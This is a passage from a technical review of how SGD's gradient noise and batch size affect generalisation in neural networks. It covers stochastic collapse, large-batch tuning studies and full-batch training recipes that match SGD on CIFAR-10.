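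The researchers leave open whether sparser features caused the lower test error. The runs also varied the learning rate at a fixed batch size, which changes both step length and noise strength.

### Stochastic collapse

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, describe another way noise could simplify a deep network. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, and the unit outputs zero for a zero input, then the gradient for those weights is zero on every example, so neither the full gradient nor the noise can move them away from zero. Similarly, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients from every batch, so they stay identical. Near either state, the noise that would move the weights away from it shrinks as they approach it, as in the multiplicative random walk.

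A single parameter w with the loss ¼(w² − s)² shows when noise can drive a parameter to zero against the gradient. The loss is lowest at w = ±√s and has a local maximum at w = 0. The noise has a standard deviation of ζ|w| per unit of time, so it vanishes at zero. Near zero, the gradient makes the logarithm of |w| rise at a rate of s, and the noise makes it fall at a rate of ζ²/2. If ζ²/2 is greater than s, the parameter collapses to zero. Otherwise it keeps moving, and w² averages s − ζ²/2.

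The same equation describes a two-layer linear network under simplifying assumptions, where w² is the learned strength of a pattern and s is its target strength. With ζ²/2 = 0.2, SGD learns patterns with target strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 at average strengths of 0.8, 0.3 and 0. If the weakest patterns come mostly from errors in the training labels, ignoring them improves predictions on new data.

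Lowering the learning rate later weakens the noise and lets the strong patterns recover their full strength. A collapsed pattern can return too, but it must grow back from a tiny value. In this example, the weakest pattern's |w| shrinks at a typical rate of 10% per unit of time under strong noise and grows at the same rate if the noise then disappears. Each extra unit of time at the high learning rate therefore delays its return by another unit. This could explain why a long period at a high learning rate helps even after the training loss has stopped falling.

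The result assumes that the noise, relative to w, is equally strong for every pattern. In Corlouer and colleagues' formula for exact labels, however, the noise near zero is proportional to both w and the target strength s, so it is weak for weak patterns. As s decreases, the downward pull on log |w| shrinks in proportion to s², while the upward push shrinks only in proportion to s, so weak patterns would be the least likely to collapse. Noise can selectively filter them out only if it has a source other than the errors in fitting them, such as random errors in the labels.

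In 2023 Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. In several layers they found large clusters of units whose incoming and outgoing weights were nearly identical. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units, meaning units whose weights were neither close to zero nor nearly a copy of another unit's. They also kept the learning rate at 0.1 for different lengths of time before cutting it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by about 10,000 steps, but runs with a later cut still ended with higher test accuracy and fewer independent units.

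Changing the batch size had no such consistent effect on the number of independent units. If the temperature alone controlled collapse, halving the batch size would have the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The experiments therefore link simpler networks more clearly to large steps than to noise.

### Separating noise from large steps

*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) compared SGD with full-batch GD at the same learning rates to separate the effect of noise from that of the learning rate. The analysis uses the actual updates instead of an SDE, so the results cover learning rates that are not tiny. In a problem with 20 examples and 30 inputs, three of which mattered, SGD and GD found similar solutions at small learning rates. Raising the learning rate lowered SGD's test error but increased GD's.

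Both methods shrink the effective starting scale, and do so more with larger steps, but they differ in which inputs they shrink it for. Shrinking it equally for all inputs favours a sparse solution, while shrinking it mainly for the relevant inputs puts those inputs at a disadvantage, because their weights then behave as if they had started further behind the rest.

The amount of shrinkage for each input depends on its squared gradients, which are largest early in training. Suppose the inputs are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, the three true weights are all 1, and the labels contain no errors. At the first step, the average squared gradients are as follows.

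| Gradient | Relevant input | Irrelevant input |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch of 20 examples | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Single example | 5 | 3 |

Full-batch GD shrinks the scale about eight times as strongly for a relevant input as for an irrelevant one. For SGD the ratio is only 1.7, because a single example's error affects the gradient for every input. The noise thus makes the shrinkage stronger and more even across inputs.

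At the largest learning rates, the sparse solution was too sharp for GD to stay there. The relevant weights oscillated and gradually shrank towards zero, and GD settled at a flatter solution that predicted worse. Here GD's tendency towards flat minima hurt generalisation, while SGD's noise improved it in a way that larger full-batch steps could not reproduce.

Neither noise nor large steps alone were enough in this problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that GD does not generally reach the sparsest solution, although they note exceptions, such as inputs whose average is not zero.

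### Whether the network learns features

The theory for diagonal networks suggests that more noise should help in the same way as a smaller initialisation. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, tested this in deep networks by varying the temperature η/B and a factor that multiplies the network's output. With a large factor, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its parameters, which is called lazy training. With a small factor, the weights have to move much further, and the network learns new features.

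The experiments trained two networks, one to tell odd from even digits in MNIST and the other to tell animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. Both used a loss that reaches exactly zero once the network classifies every training example correctly by a sufficient margin. Training continued until the loss reached zero, so unfinished training could not explain a poor result.

With 1,024 training images, both networks did best when they learned features, at a temperature that was a roughly constant fraction of the highest at which training converged, so noise helped there up to a point. In lazy training, raising the temperature made the digit network slightly worse at first, then better shortly before training became unstable. Higher temperatures made the CIFAR-10 network worse right up to the limit of stability. Reducing the output factor improved that network, so adding noise and reducing the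 starting scale had opposite effects.

With more training images, the lazy CIFAR-10 network also began to improve at high temperatures. The temperature at which noise started to help fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of images, so four times as many images halved it. At that temperature, the weights had changed by an amount comparable to their initial size, which suggests that noise began to help when it pushed the network out of lazy training.

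Sclocchi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting the last few examples. Noise adds weight in directions irrelevant to the task, which disturbs the predictions for examples near the boundary between the classes. The useful weights must then grow to classify those examples correctly, which takes longer and moves the network further from its starting point. In a linear classifier they studied for comparison, noise made all the weights larger but did not align the boundary any better with the true one.

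In these diagrams, the learning rate varies and the batch size is fixed. According to a separate check, the batches were small enough for the ratio η/B to determine the behaviour, but the comparison does not include full-batch training.

### Learning in irrelevant directions

More recently, Demir and Doğan (2026) found in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* that SGD's behaviour in irrelevant directions is directly harmful. They studied a two-layer network whose target depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. They split each unit's incoming weights into a part along those directions and a remainder that carries no information about the target.

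At each step, every unit's remainder moves along the same random input, by an amount that depends on the same prediction error. The remainders therefore become correlated, and their effects on the prediction don't cancel when the network averages over its units, as independent noise mostly would. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the largest correlated component had a variance per unit equal to 40% of the variance in the useful directions. This share stayed about the same as the network grew.

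Demir and Doğan then trained a network with 300 inputs and 300 units, keeping the directions of the remainders fixed and training everything else. Its test error was lower than with ordinary SGD, even though both learned the useful direction at a similar rate. A further simplified version, with 301 trainable parameters instead of 90,300, did about as well as the frozen one.

These experiments used only single-pass SGD with one example per step, so they do not show that full-batch training would do better. Freezing the directions also stopped the remainders from growing longer, so the improvement may not come from removing the correlations. The method also requires knowing the relevant directions in advance, which is possible only in an artificial problem.

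Diagonal networks behave differently because their noise takes a different form. The noise in an unnecessary weight shrinks as the parameters that produce that weight shrink. In an ordinary first layer, the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to the input and to the unit's outgoing weight, so it does not vanish when an irrelevant incoming weight is zero. As long as the unit is useful, noise keeps pushing its irrelevant weights away from zero. Noise can therefore remove whole units while leaving nonzero irrelevant weights in the units that remain.

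### When simpler is worse

Sparsity helps only if the target is itself sparse. In the two-input example at the start of this section, suppose the label is instead 0.4 times the first input plus 0.8 times the second. The dense fit from a large start now has no test error, while the sparse fit has a test error of 0.20. The training example is the same for both targets, so we can't tell from it which fit is better.

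Stochastic collapse carries the same risk, because it discards weak patterns whether real or accidental. In the earlier example, a real pattern of strength 0.1 would disappear along with label errors of the same strength. A network trained for long enough at the high learning rate might not recover the pattern before training ended.

Too much noise can also prevent a network from fitting its data. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a network with one input and 100 rectified linear units on 12 points. Large steps produced a simple function with few bends that fitted the points well. Still larger steps made the function too simple to pass through all of them.

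## Does the small-batch advantage survive fair tuning?

Most proposed explanations start from the observation that small batches give better test accuracy. Critics replied that large batches had done worse only because researchers had tuned them badly or given them too few steps. Later experiments showed that this was often but not always true. On several image networks, very large batches still do worse after a learning-rate search and with the same number of steps, although moderately large batches can beat small ones.

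### The 2016 comparison

Keskar and colleagues compared batches of 256 examples with batches containing a tenth of the training set, or 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. They trained six networks with Adam, each from five random starts, until the loss stopped improving.

| Network | Training accuracy, small / large batch (%) | Test accuracy, small / large batch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 99.66 / 99.92 | 98.03 / 97.81 |
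| Fully connected, TIMIT | 99.99 / 98.35 | 64.02 / 59.45 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.89 / 99.66 | 80.04 / 77.26 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.99 / 99.99 | 89.24 / 87.26 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.56 / 99.88 | 49.58 / 46.45 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.10 / 99.57 | 63.08 / 57.81 |

Except on TIMIT, the large-batch networks fitted the training data about as well as the small-batch networks, so unfinished training was not an obvious explanation. They also ended in much sharper minima, as measured by how far the loss could rise within a tiny box around the final parameters. For the deep CIFAR-10 network, sharpness was about 9 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training.

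A further experiment trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved a copy after each epoch, and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs gave the usual poor results of large-batch training, but later copies reached good test accuracy and lower sharpness. Small batches therefore seemed to matter most early in training, which fits the 2026 finding that SGD settles on a valley early.

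Keskar and colleagues did not describe a separate learning-rate search for each batch size, which weakens their comparison. Smith and colleagues summarise the result as a drop in test accuracy that often appears when the batch size grows and the learning rate stays the same. With plain SGD, the temperature of the gradient noise is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so making the batch 20 times larger at the same learning rate cuts the temperature to a twentieth. A higher learning rate might have restored it.

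The link between sharpness and poor test accuracy was also weaker than it first appeared. When Keskar and colleagues trained on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored images, large batches came close to or beat small ones in test accuracy. The deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% with large batches and 89.82% with small ones, even though large-batch training still ended in a fairly sharp minimum, with a measured sharpness of 469.

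### Training for as many steps

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the drop in generalisation at large batch sizes to the smaller number of updates. For the same number of epochs, training with a batch size of 4,096 makes one update for every 32 made with a batch size of 128. They found that the parameters' distance from their starting point grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, at every batch size. If good minima lie far from the starting point, a run with few updates may not reach them.

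They trained with momentum and made three changes to large-batch training. First they raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Then they changed batch normalisation, which rescales a unit's outputs using their mean and variance over the current batch. "Ghost" batch normalisation computes these statistics on small groups of 128 examples, even when the step uses thousands. Finally they lengthened training until large-batch training had as many updates as small-batch training. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent, measured on images outside the training set.

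| Network | Small batch | Large batch | + higher learning rate | + ghost batches | + equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar's shallow network, CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.4 | 88.20 |
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 91.50 | 93.03 |
| Keskar's shallow network, CIFAR-100 | 61.25 | 51.50 | 57.38 | 57.5 | 63.20 |
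| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70 | 68.15 | 69.05 | 71.20 | 73.57 |

The small batch was 256 for the Wide-ResNet and 128 for the other networks. With all three changes, the large batch matched or slightly outperformed the small one on every network. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that large batches have no inherent generalisation problem.

This is strong evidence that a batch of 4,096 can work as well as one of 128, but it doesn't show that noise is unnecessary, because the experiment preserved the noise by design. The random part of an update has a covariance proportional to η²/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so scaling η in proportion to √B keeps the covariance constant. Both runs also took the same number of updates, so the large-batch run received about as much total random displacement as the small-batch run, if the gradients were equally varied.

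Hoffer and colleagues also tried keeping the old learning rate and multiplying each example's gradient by a random number with an average of 1. This restored the noise directly and worked about as well as the higher learning rate. Dropout and label noise did not help, and Hoffer and colleagues suggested that this was because such noise has a different covariance from SGD's. In a 2020 experiment by HaoChen and colleagues, however, label noise did bring large-batch training up to the level of small batches.

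### Scaling the learning rate on ImageNet

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues reported in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), a few weeks after Hoffer and colleagues' paper, that large batches could do well without extra epochs. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet for 90 epochs at every batch size. They set the learning rate to 0.1 for a batch of 256 and scaled it in proportion to the batch size. For large batches, they added a warm-up that raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, because the network changes too quickly at the start for the scaling rule to hold.

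| Batch size | Learning rate | Start of training | Validation error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | No warm-up | 23.60 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Gradual warm-up | 23.74 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | No warm-up | 24.84 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | Five epochs at 0.1, then a jump | 25.88 |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | Gradual warm-up | 26.22 |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | Same rate as the small batch | 41.67 |

With a suitable learning rate and a gradual warm-up, the larger batch's validation error came within 0.14 percentage points of the smaller batch's, and their training curves nearly matched after about 20 epochs. Without the warm-up, validation error rose by about 1.2 points and training error by about 2.1, so the network had trained badly rather than overfitted. Above a batch size of 8,192, validation error climbed, but training error was also higher throughout. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty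 with large batches on ImageNet was optimisation.

The experiment supports the linear scaling rule, but since that rule keeps the temperature constant, it too preserved the noise.

The square-root rule that worked for Hoffer and colleagues failed here, probably because the two teams used different training budgets. With the number of epochs fixed, a batch 32 times larger makes 1/32 as many updates. The square-root rule makes each step only √32, or about 5.7, times as large, so the sum of the step sizes is about 5.7 times smaller than in the small-batch run. Hoffer and colleagues compensated by adding epochs.

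### Tuning every batch size

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger study, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimiser. They tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the momentum separately for each batch size instead of using the scaling rules, and counted the steps needed to reach a target error on new data.

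For every combination, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps, then reduced it by less, and eventually didn't reduce it at all. The batch size at which the reductions stopped varied greatly, and no simple rule, including the linear rule, predicted the best learning rate for every combination.

Shallue and colleagues argued that differences in tuning and budget explained many of the contradictions between earlier papers. They found no evidence that larger batches necessarily harm performance on new data, but said large batches might need extra regularisation.

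Smith and colleagues point out that Shallue and colleagues' own results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed worse test performance at large batch sizes. Shallue and colleagues argued that more explicit regularisation could narrow the difference. If so, noise may have been providing regularisation that a penalty can also provide. Full-batch training with added penalties takes this idea further.

### Batch normalisation changes two things at once

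With ordinary batch normalisation, the network's output for one image, and so its loss, depends on the other images in the batch. Goyal and colleagues point out that normalising over a different number of images therefore changes the loss function. To vary the batch size without changing the loss function, they always calculated the normalisation statistics over groups of 32 images.

The group size also affects how much noise batch normalisation adds to the activations. For a group of n independent examples, the error in the estimated mean is typically 1/√n of the values' standard deviation, which is 12.5% for a group of 64 and 1.6% for a group of 4,096. A large-batch run with ordinary batch normalisation therefore has less noise in both its activations and its gradients, and either reduction could cause a drop in test accuracy.

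All six networks in the 2016 comparison used batch normalisation. Hoffer and colleagues' results suggest that this was not the main problem in that comparison, since ghost batches added only 0.25 and 0.12 points on Keskar's two shallow convolutional networks. But they added 1.2 points on ResNet-44 and 2.9 on VGG, so in other networks the effect of batch normalisation can be as large as the differences that researchers attribute to gradient noise.

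Splitting a batch across several processors can hide the problem, because each processor often computes the normalisation statistics for only its own part, which amounts to ghost batch normalisation. A single processor would compute them over the whole batch. Two laboratories could therefore report different results for the same nominal batch size.

Ghost batches keep the group size fixed, but which examples share a group is still random. Networks without batch normalisation therefore give a cleaner test of gradient noise.

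### Equal steps and a learning-rate search

In 2020 Smith and colleagues combined the precautions from these studies and extended the comparison to much larger batches. They trained a 16-4 Wide-ResNet, which has 16 layers that are four times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 with momentum. Every run lasted 9,765 updates and used ghost batches of 64. They held the learning rate constant for the first half of training, then halved it every 488 updates.

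At each batch size, they tried a range of learning rates, trained 15 networks at each rate, and averaged the best 12 to exclude failed runs. The last column gives the effective learning rate (adjusted for momentum) that produced the highest test accuracy.

| Batch size | Passes over the data | Test accuracy (%) | Final training loss | Best effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 93.5 | 0.232 | 4 |
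| 512 | 100 | 94.2 | 0.171 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 94.5 | 0.107 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 400 | 94.9 | 0.058 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 800 | 94.7 | 0.025 | 16 |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 94.6 | 0.017 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 92.5 | 0.019 | 32 |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 89.9 | 0.039 | 32 |

Accuracy on new images first rises with batch size because runs with the smallest batches have not finished fitting the training data. A run with a batch size of 256 makes only 50 passes over the images, with noisy gradients, and ends with a training loss of 0.232. Larger batches give more accurate steps, and up to 2,048 the better fit also improves accuracy on new images. Comparing only 256 with 2,048 would therefore suggest that noise is harmful.

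The pattern reverses above a batch size of 2,048. The two largest batches fit the training data better than the batch of 2,048, but their test accuracy is 2.4 and 5.0 points lower. Underfitting cannot explain this, since an underfitted network would have a higher training loss. The comparison between 8,192 and 16,384 is even clearer, because the training losses are almost the same but test accuracy falls from 94.6% to 92.5%.

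The drop might instead come from too many passes over the data (epochs). Smith and colleagues found that shorter runs did not improve test accuracy for the batch of 16,384. They also trained the same network with a batch of 64 for up to 6,400 epochs, as many as for the largest batch. Test accuracy levelled off after about 800 epochs and did not collapse. With batch normalisation, then, training for 6,400 epochs seriously reduced test accuracy only when the batches were very large.

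The pattern also appeared in other Wide-ResNets. The table compares the best batch size in each experiment with a larger one that reached a lower training loss.

| Network and data | Best batch: test accuracy, training loss | Larger batch: test accuracy, training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16-4, CIFAR-10, no batch normalisation | 128: 94.6%, 0.122 | 1,024: 93.8%, 0.028 |
| 28-10, CIFAR-100, batch normalisation | 2,048: 80.2%, 0.132 | 8,192: 78.1%, 0.045 |
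| 28-10, CIFAR-100, no batch normalisation | 128: 79.4%, 0.0011 | 1,024: 76.0%, 0.0009 |

Changes in batch-normalisation statistics cannot explain the whole effect, because it also appears in networks without batch normalisation. Repeated data is harder to rule out as a cause in those networks. They were trained for 156,250 updates, and in all four Wide-ResNet experiments the best batch size was the one that gave 400 passes over the data. At a batch size of 64, the CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation also began to lose test accuracy beyond 400 epochs. Overtraining may therefore explain some of the decline in these networks. Smith and colleagues' check at a batch size of 16,384 does not address this, because that network used batch normalisation.

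A small language model also did worse on new text when trained with large batches, despite fitting its training text better. The effect was slight in an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Its test error rose from 2.91 to 2.98 as the batch size grew from 64 to 4,096.

The strength of the noise does not predict test accuracy by itself. For batches without repeated examples, it is proportional to η(1/B − 1/N), where N is the number of training examples. At the best learning rates in the CIFAR-10 table, the noise with a batch of 8,192 was about a third as strong as with 16,384, yet test accuracy was 2.1 points higher. The learning rate for the batch of 16,384 was eight times as high, so training may have been unstable at that rate and had too little noise at lower ones.

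Smith and colleagues chose the learning rates by test accuracy, which makes every result look slightly better than it should but treats all batch sizes alike. They caution that their conclusions apply only to the networks and learning-rate schedule they used, and that a different schedule might let large batches do as well as small ones.

### The optimal temperature

In the same study, Smith and colleagues tested whether the best amount of noise depends on how long training lasts. They fixed the batch size at 64, varied training from 50 to 6,400 epochs, and searched at each length for the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss and the one that gave the highest test accuracy.

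For the Wide-ResNet with batch normalisation, the best learning rate for training loss fell by a factor of 16 as training grew 128 times longer. Optimisation theory predicts this, because a longer run can take smaller, more precise steps. The best learning rate for test accuracy fell only by a factor of two, and without batch normalisation it didn't fall at all.

The networks that did best on new data were trained with large, noisy steps, even when there was plenty of time for smaller ones. If lower training loss were all that mattered, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy should have fallen along with the one that gave the lowest training loss. Smith and colleagues concluded that there is an optimal temperature, which depends little on the length of training and leads the network to parameters that do well on new data.

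Their usual schedule divided the initial learning rate by about a thousand by the end of training, so the result might have reflected a need for a large final rate rather than a large initial one. They therefore tuned the initial and final rates separately. As the budget grew beyond 400 epochs, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed constant while the best final rate fell rapidly. Compared with the best rates for training loss, the best rates for test accuracy were higher at the start and lower at the end. Noise seems to help early in training, after which the network needs a period with little noise to settle.

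The result shows that saving time does not explain the preference for a high learning rate, which the equal-steps experiment could not establish. It is weaker evidence about noise, because changing the learning rate at a fixed batch size also changes the step length. Ranade and Sahai list several ways besides gradient noise that a large learning rate can improve generalisation, including better use of fresh data and adaptation to curvature. To separate noise from step length, researchers would need to vary the batch size as well and check that the best learning rate changes in proportion.

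The autoencoder was again an exception. Its best learning rate for test error fell as training grew longer, while its best learning rate for training error stayed roughly constant. At higher learning rates, it overfitted before the first cut, so stopping early mattered more than noise.

### The same confounds in 2026

Recent papers seem to cite or assume the older results more often than they repeat the experiment with equal steps and a learning-rate search. The original problems recur in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, April 2026). Johannsen trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs at a range of batch sizes, with five random seeds for each.

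| | Batch of 32 | Batch of 2,048 | Full batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Approximate number of updates | 125,000 | 2,000 | 80 |
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% | 36.7% |
| Test accuracy | 85.52% | 83.27% | 32.71% |

Johannsen takes the difference of more than 50 points between the first and last columns as evidence for "the critical role of stochasticity". But the full-batch network had barely started to learn. Compared with the network trained with a batch of 32, it processed a tenth as many images, and its number of updates multiplied by its learning rate was nearly 8,000 times smaller. Its gap between training and test accuracy was the smallest in the study, at about 4 points, because it had not learned enough to memorise much.

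The comparison between batches of 32 and 2,048 is better, since both networks classified every training image correctly. But the smaller batch made over 60 times as many updates, and there was no separate learning-rate search. The study describes its learning rates as proportional to batch size, but the actual rates gave the batch of 32 about three times the temperature of the batch of 2,048. From a batch of 128 to one of 1,024, the temperature was constant and test accuracy fell by only 0.55 points. Most of the 2.25-point difference therefore arose where the temperature also changed, which is consistent with a benefit from noise. The network also used batch normalisation on a single processor, so the normalisation statistics probably became more precise as the batch grew.

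Other 2026 work addresses different questions. The batch-size experiments of Liao and colleagues, for example, concern sharpness. *Tula* (2026) is about faster training on many processors. It starts from the view that small-batch noise leads to flatter minima and better generalisation, and it rescales large-batch gradients to imitate small-batch ones. Moderate fixed scaling improved accuracy over ordinary large-batch training, while too much made it worse. But rescaling a gradient also changes the step length, so the improvement could come from a better effective learning rate.

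## Full-batch training that matches SGD without noise

In the equal-steps experiments, very large batches did worse on new images even after a learning-rate search. Noise may still be unnecessary, because some other change to full-batch training might bring the same benefit. In 2021 Geiping and colleagues made full-batch training match SGD on CIFAR-10 with a set of changes. One of these uses the gradients on small blocks of images, which ordinary full-batch training averages together, so it is debatable how much of SGD they had removed. Other researchers make the stronger claim that networks generalise mainly because of their architecture and would do so even if their weights came from random guessing.

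### The argument for replacing noise

Geiping and colleagues credit SGD with two advantages over full-batch GD. It makes optimisation easier, because training is more stable and progresses faster for the same computation. It also favours parameters at which every mini-batch has a small gradient, through the hidden penalty described earlier. If full-batch training can gain both advantages by other means, noise is only one way of producing them, and they would consider any further benefit from noise minor.

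Geiping and colleagues also argue that researchers have spent years choosing networks, learning rates and schedules that work well with small batches, so a poor full-batch result under the same settings may only reflect those settings. Earlier attempts to retune had not been enough, though. *The Limit of the Batch Size*, a 2020 study they cite, found that full-batch GD could not reach SGD's performance even with long training.

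One success would be enough, so they aimed for accuracy at any cost in computation.

### From 75% to 95.7%

The SGD baseline was a ResNet-18 trained for 300 epochs with a batch size of 128, momentum, and random flips and crops of the images. Geiping and colleagues then switched to full batches and changed the training in stages. They computed batch-normalisation statistics on fixed blocks of 128 images, or 32 in the last stage. They measured accuracy on images outside the training set.

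| Training | Updates | Final training loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch of 128 | 117,000 | 0.0017 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36 |
| + gradient clipping | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85 |
| + gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54 |
| + blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68 |

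The first full-batch network did badly mainly because it had hardly trained. It made one update per epoch, so 300 epochs gave it only 300 updates, and its training loss was about 300 times that of SGD. Training for longer partly fixed this. In the longer run, the learning rate rose slowly to 0.4 over 400 steps and then fell to about 0.1.

Full-batch training tends to approach the edge of stability, and in the longer run the loss repeatedly spiked before recovering. Much smaller learning rates prevented the spikes but slowed training. Geiping and colleagues instead used gradient clipping, which shortens the full gradient to a length of 0.25 whenever it is longer. Clipping leaves the gradient's direction unchanged, so it acts like a lower learning rate wherever the gradient is large. Some spikes remained, but accuracy rose by more than six percentage points.

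The clipped network fitted the training data as closely as the SGD network, but its accuracy was still 1.85 points lower. Poor optimisation therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the original 20-point difference, and a direct effect of noise on generalisation might explain the rest.

To close the gap, they added the hidden penalty to the loss explicitly, treating each block of 128 images as a batch. They computed each block's gradient twice, once at the current point and once a tiny distance uphill, and used the difference to work out which way to move the parameters. This avoids calculating second derivatives but doubles the computation.

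At a learning rate of 0.4, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.85% to 94.70%, and blocks of 32 raised it to 94.97%. Doubling the learning rate produced the rest of the improvement, but without the penalty it reduced accuracy from 93.85% to 93.75%. The penalty's coefficient is proportional to the learning rate, so it doubled too, and the stronger penalty may have mattered more than the larger steps.

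Clipping was still needed. A single run with the penalty but no clipping reached 91.08%, and one with a tenth of the learning rate and 40,000 steps reached 92.19%. Adding the penalty to SGD changed its accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. The penalty helped full-batch training much more than it helped SGD, as expected if SGD already has a similar penalty.

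With the same settings, full-batch training beat the SGD baseline on three larger networks, by 0.4 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 and by 0.3 on DenseNet-121. On VGG-16, Geiping and colleagues relaxed the clipping, and full-batch training was still 0.5 points behind the baseline.

Full-batch training is still impractical. The final recipe needs ten times as many passes over the data as the SGD baseline, and the penalty doubles the work in each pass.

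### Removing the other sources of randomness

When training uses random flips and crops, each image changes slightly at every step, so even a full-batch gradient is random. Geiping and colleagues removed this randomness in two ways.

First, they trained without augmentation. The full-batch recipe reached 89.17% accuracy, well above SGD's 84.32% with its usual settings. But just doubling SGD's learning rate to 0.2 raised its accuracy to 90.07%, 0.9 points above full-batch training.

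Second, they generated ten random variants of each image before training and kept them fixed, giving a dataset of 500,000 images. The full-batch recipe reached 95.11% in a single run. SGD, which used one of the ten variants of each image in every epoch, averaged 95.20%. Full-batch training without clipping or the penalty reached only 88.44%. Augmentation therefore seems to help by supplying more varied images, whether or not they vary randomly during training. Matching SGD again took much more computation. Each full-batch step processed all 500,000 images, so the run processed a hundred times as many images as SGD, not counting the extra computation for the penalty.

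Graphics processors can also add a little randomness, because they may sum numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. When Geiping and colleagues made the calculations exactly repeatable, the version with random augmentation still reached 95.66%, so random rounding errors were not replacing the effect of gradient noise.

### Splitting the data without shuffling it

Another experiment kept SGD's small batches but removed the shuffling, so every epoch used the same batches in the same order. Accuracy fell only from 95.70% to 95.25%, and even that drop seems to come from batch normalisation, which works better when the images in each batch change between epochs. With group normalisation, which treats every image separately, accuracy was 94.44% without shuffling and 94.55% with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

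So in this experiment, SGD keeps most of its advantage over plain full-batch training even when the sequence of batches is predictable. Splitting the data into batches therefore matters much more than choosing them at random. Each batch's gradient still differs from the full gradient, and the network still gets 390 updates per epoch.

A third comparison casts doubt on the penalty as an explanation of SGD's performance. In theory, the noise part of the penalty appears in the average motion of the parameters when SGD uses each image once per epoch, but not when it draws images independently. Yet both methods reached 95.70%. The random motion that remains with independent draws may have much the same effect as the penalty, as it does with label noise near an exact fit. Or the penalty may not be the main reason SGD does well on this network.

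### What the penalty puts back

A defender of gradient noise can object that the full-batch recipe still involves gradient noise in the relevant sense. The penalty uses the gradients of small blocks, so it includes their variance, which is the strength of the noise SGD would have with batches of the same size. The recipe therefore calculates the strength of this noise at every step and trains the network to reduce it.

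Near the end of training, the variance makes up almost the whole penalty. In the earlier problem with losses ½w² and (3/2)(w − 4)², the two gradients at the minimum, w = 3, are 3 and −3. The full gradient is zero there, so penalising it would have no effect. The average squared gradient of the separate examples is 9, all of it variance.

The results fit this objection. Smaller blocks have noisier gradients, and reducing them from 128 to 32 images improved accuracy at both learning rates. The change also affected batch normalisation, but without the penalty, blocks of 32 lowered the clipped network's accuracy to 93.43%, so the improvement probably came from the penalty. Novack and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that penalties on small groups of images worked much better than penalties on large ones. Geiping and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a method closely related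 to a gradient penalty, on the full gradient, and accuracy averaged only 68.77%. But they did not use clipping, and the results varied so much between runs that instability may explain the low accuracy. A cleaner test would keep the clipping and penalise only the full gradient.

The recipe does not copy SGD exactly either. At the peak learning rates, its coefficient is eight times what the formula gives for the SGD baseline, and using blocks of 32 multiplies the noise part by another four. These factors are only a rough guide because the formula ignores momentum, which both methods used.

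Despite this objection, the experiment shows that training need not be random, because the blocks were fixed, every step followed an exactly computed direction, and the network generalised as well as with SGD. The objection does limit what one can infer about the information that training needs. For instance, the recipe's success is compatible with the lower bound in *Never Go Full Batch*, because the penalty uses more than the full-batch loss and its gradient. On CIFAR-10, full-batch training reached only about 94% accuracy when the network received information about how the blocks differ only through batch normalisation.

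### Adding artificial noise to full-batch gradients

Geiping and colleagues added noise to the gradients in their first full-batch run, which should improve accuracy if gradient noise helps. The simplest version, random noise of constant strength, lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%. Noise proportional to the gradient raised it from 75.42% to 79.25%, still far below SGD.

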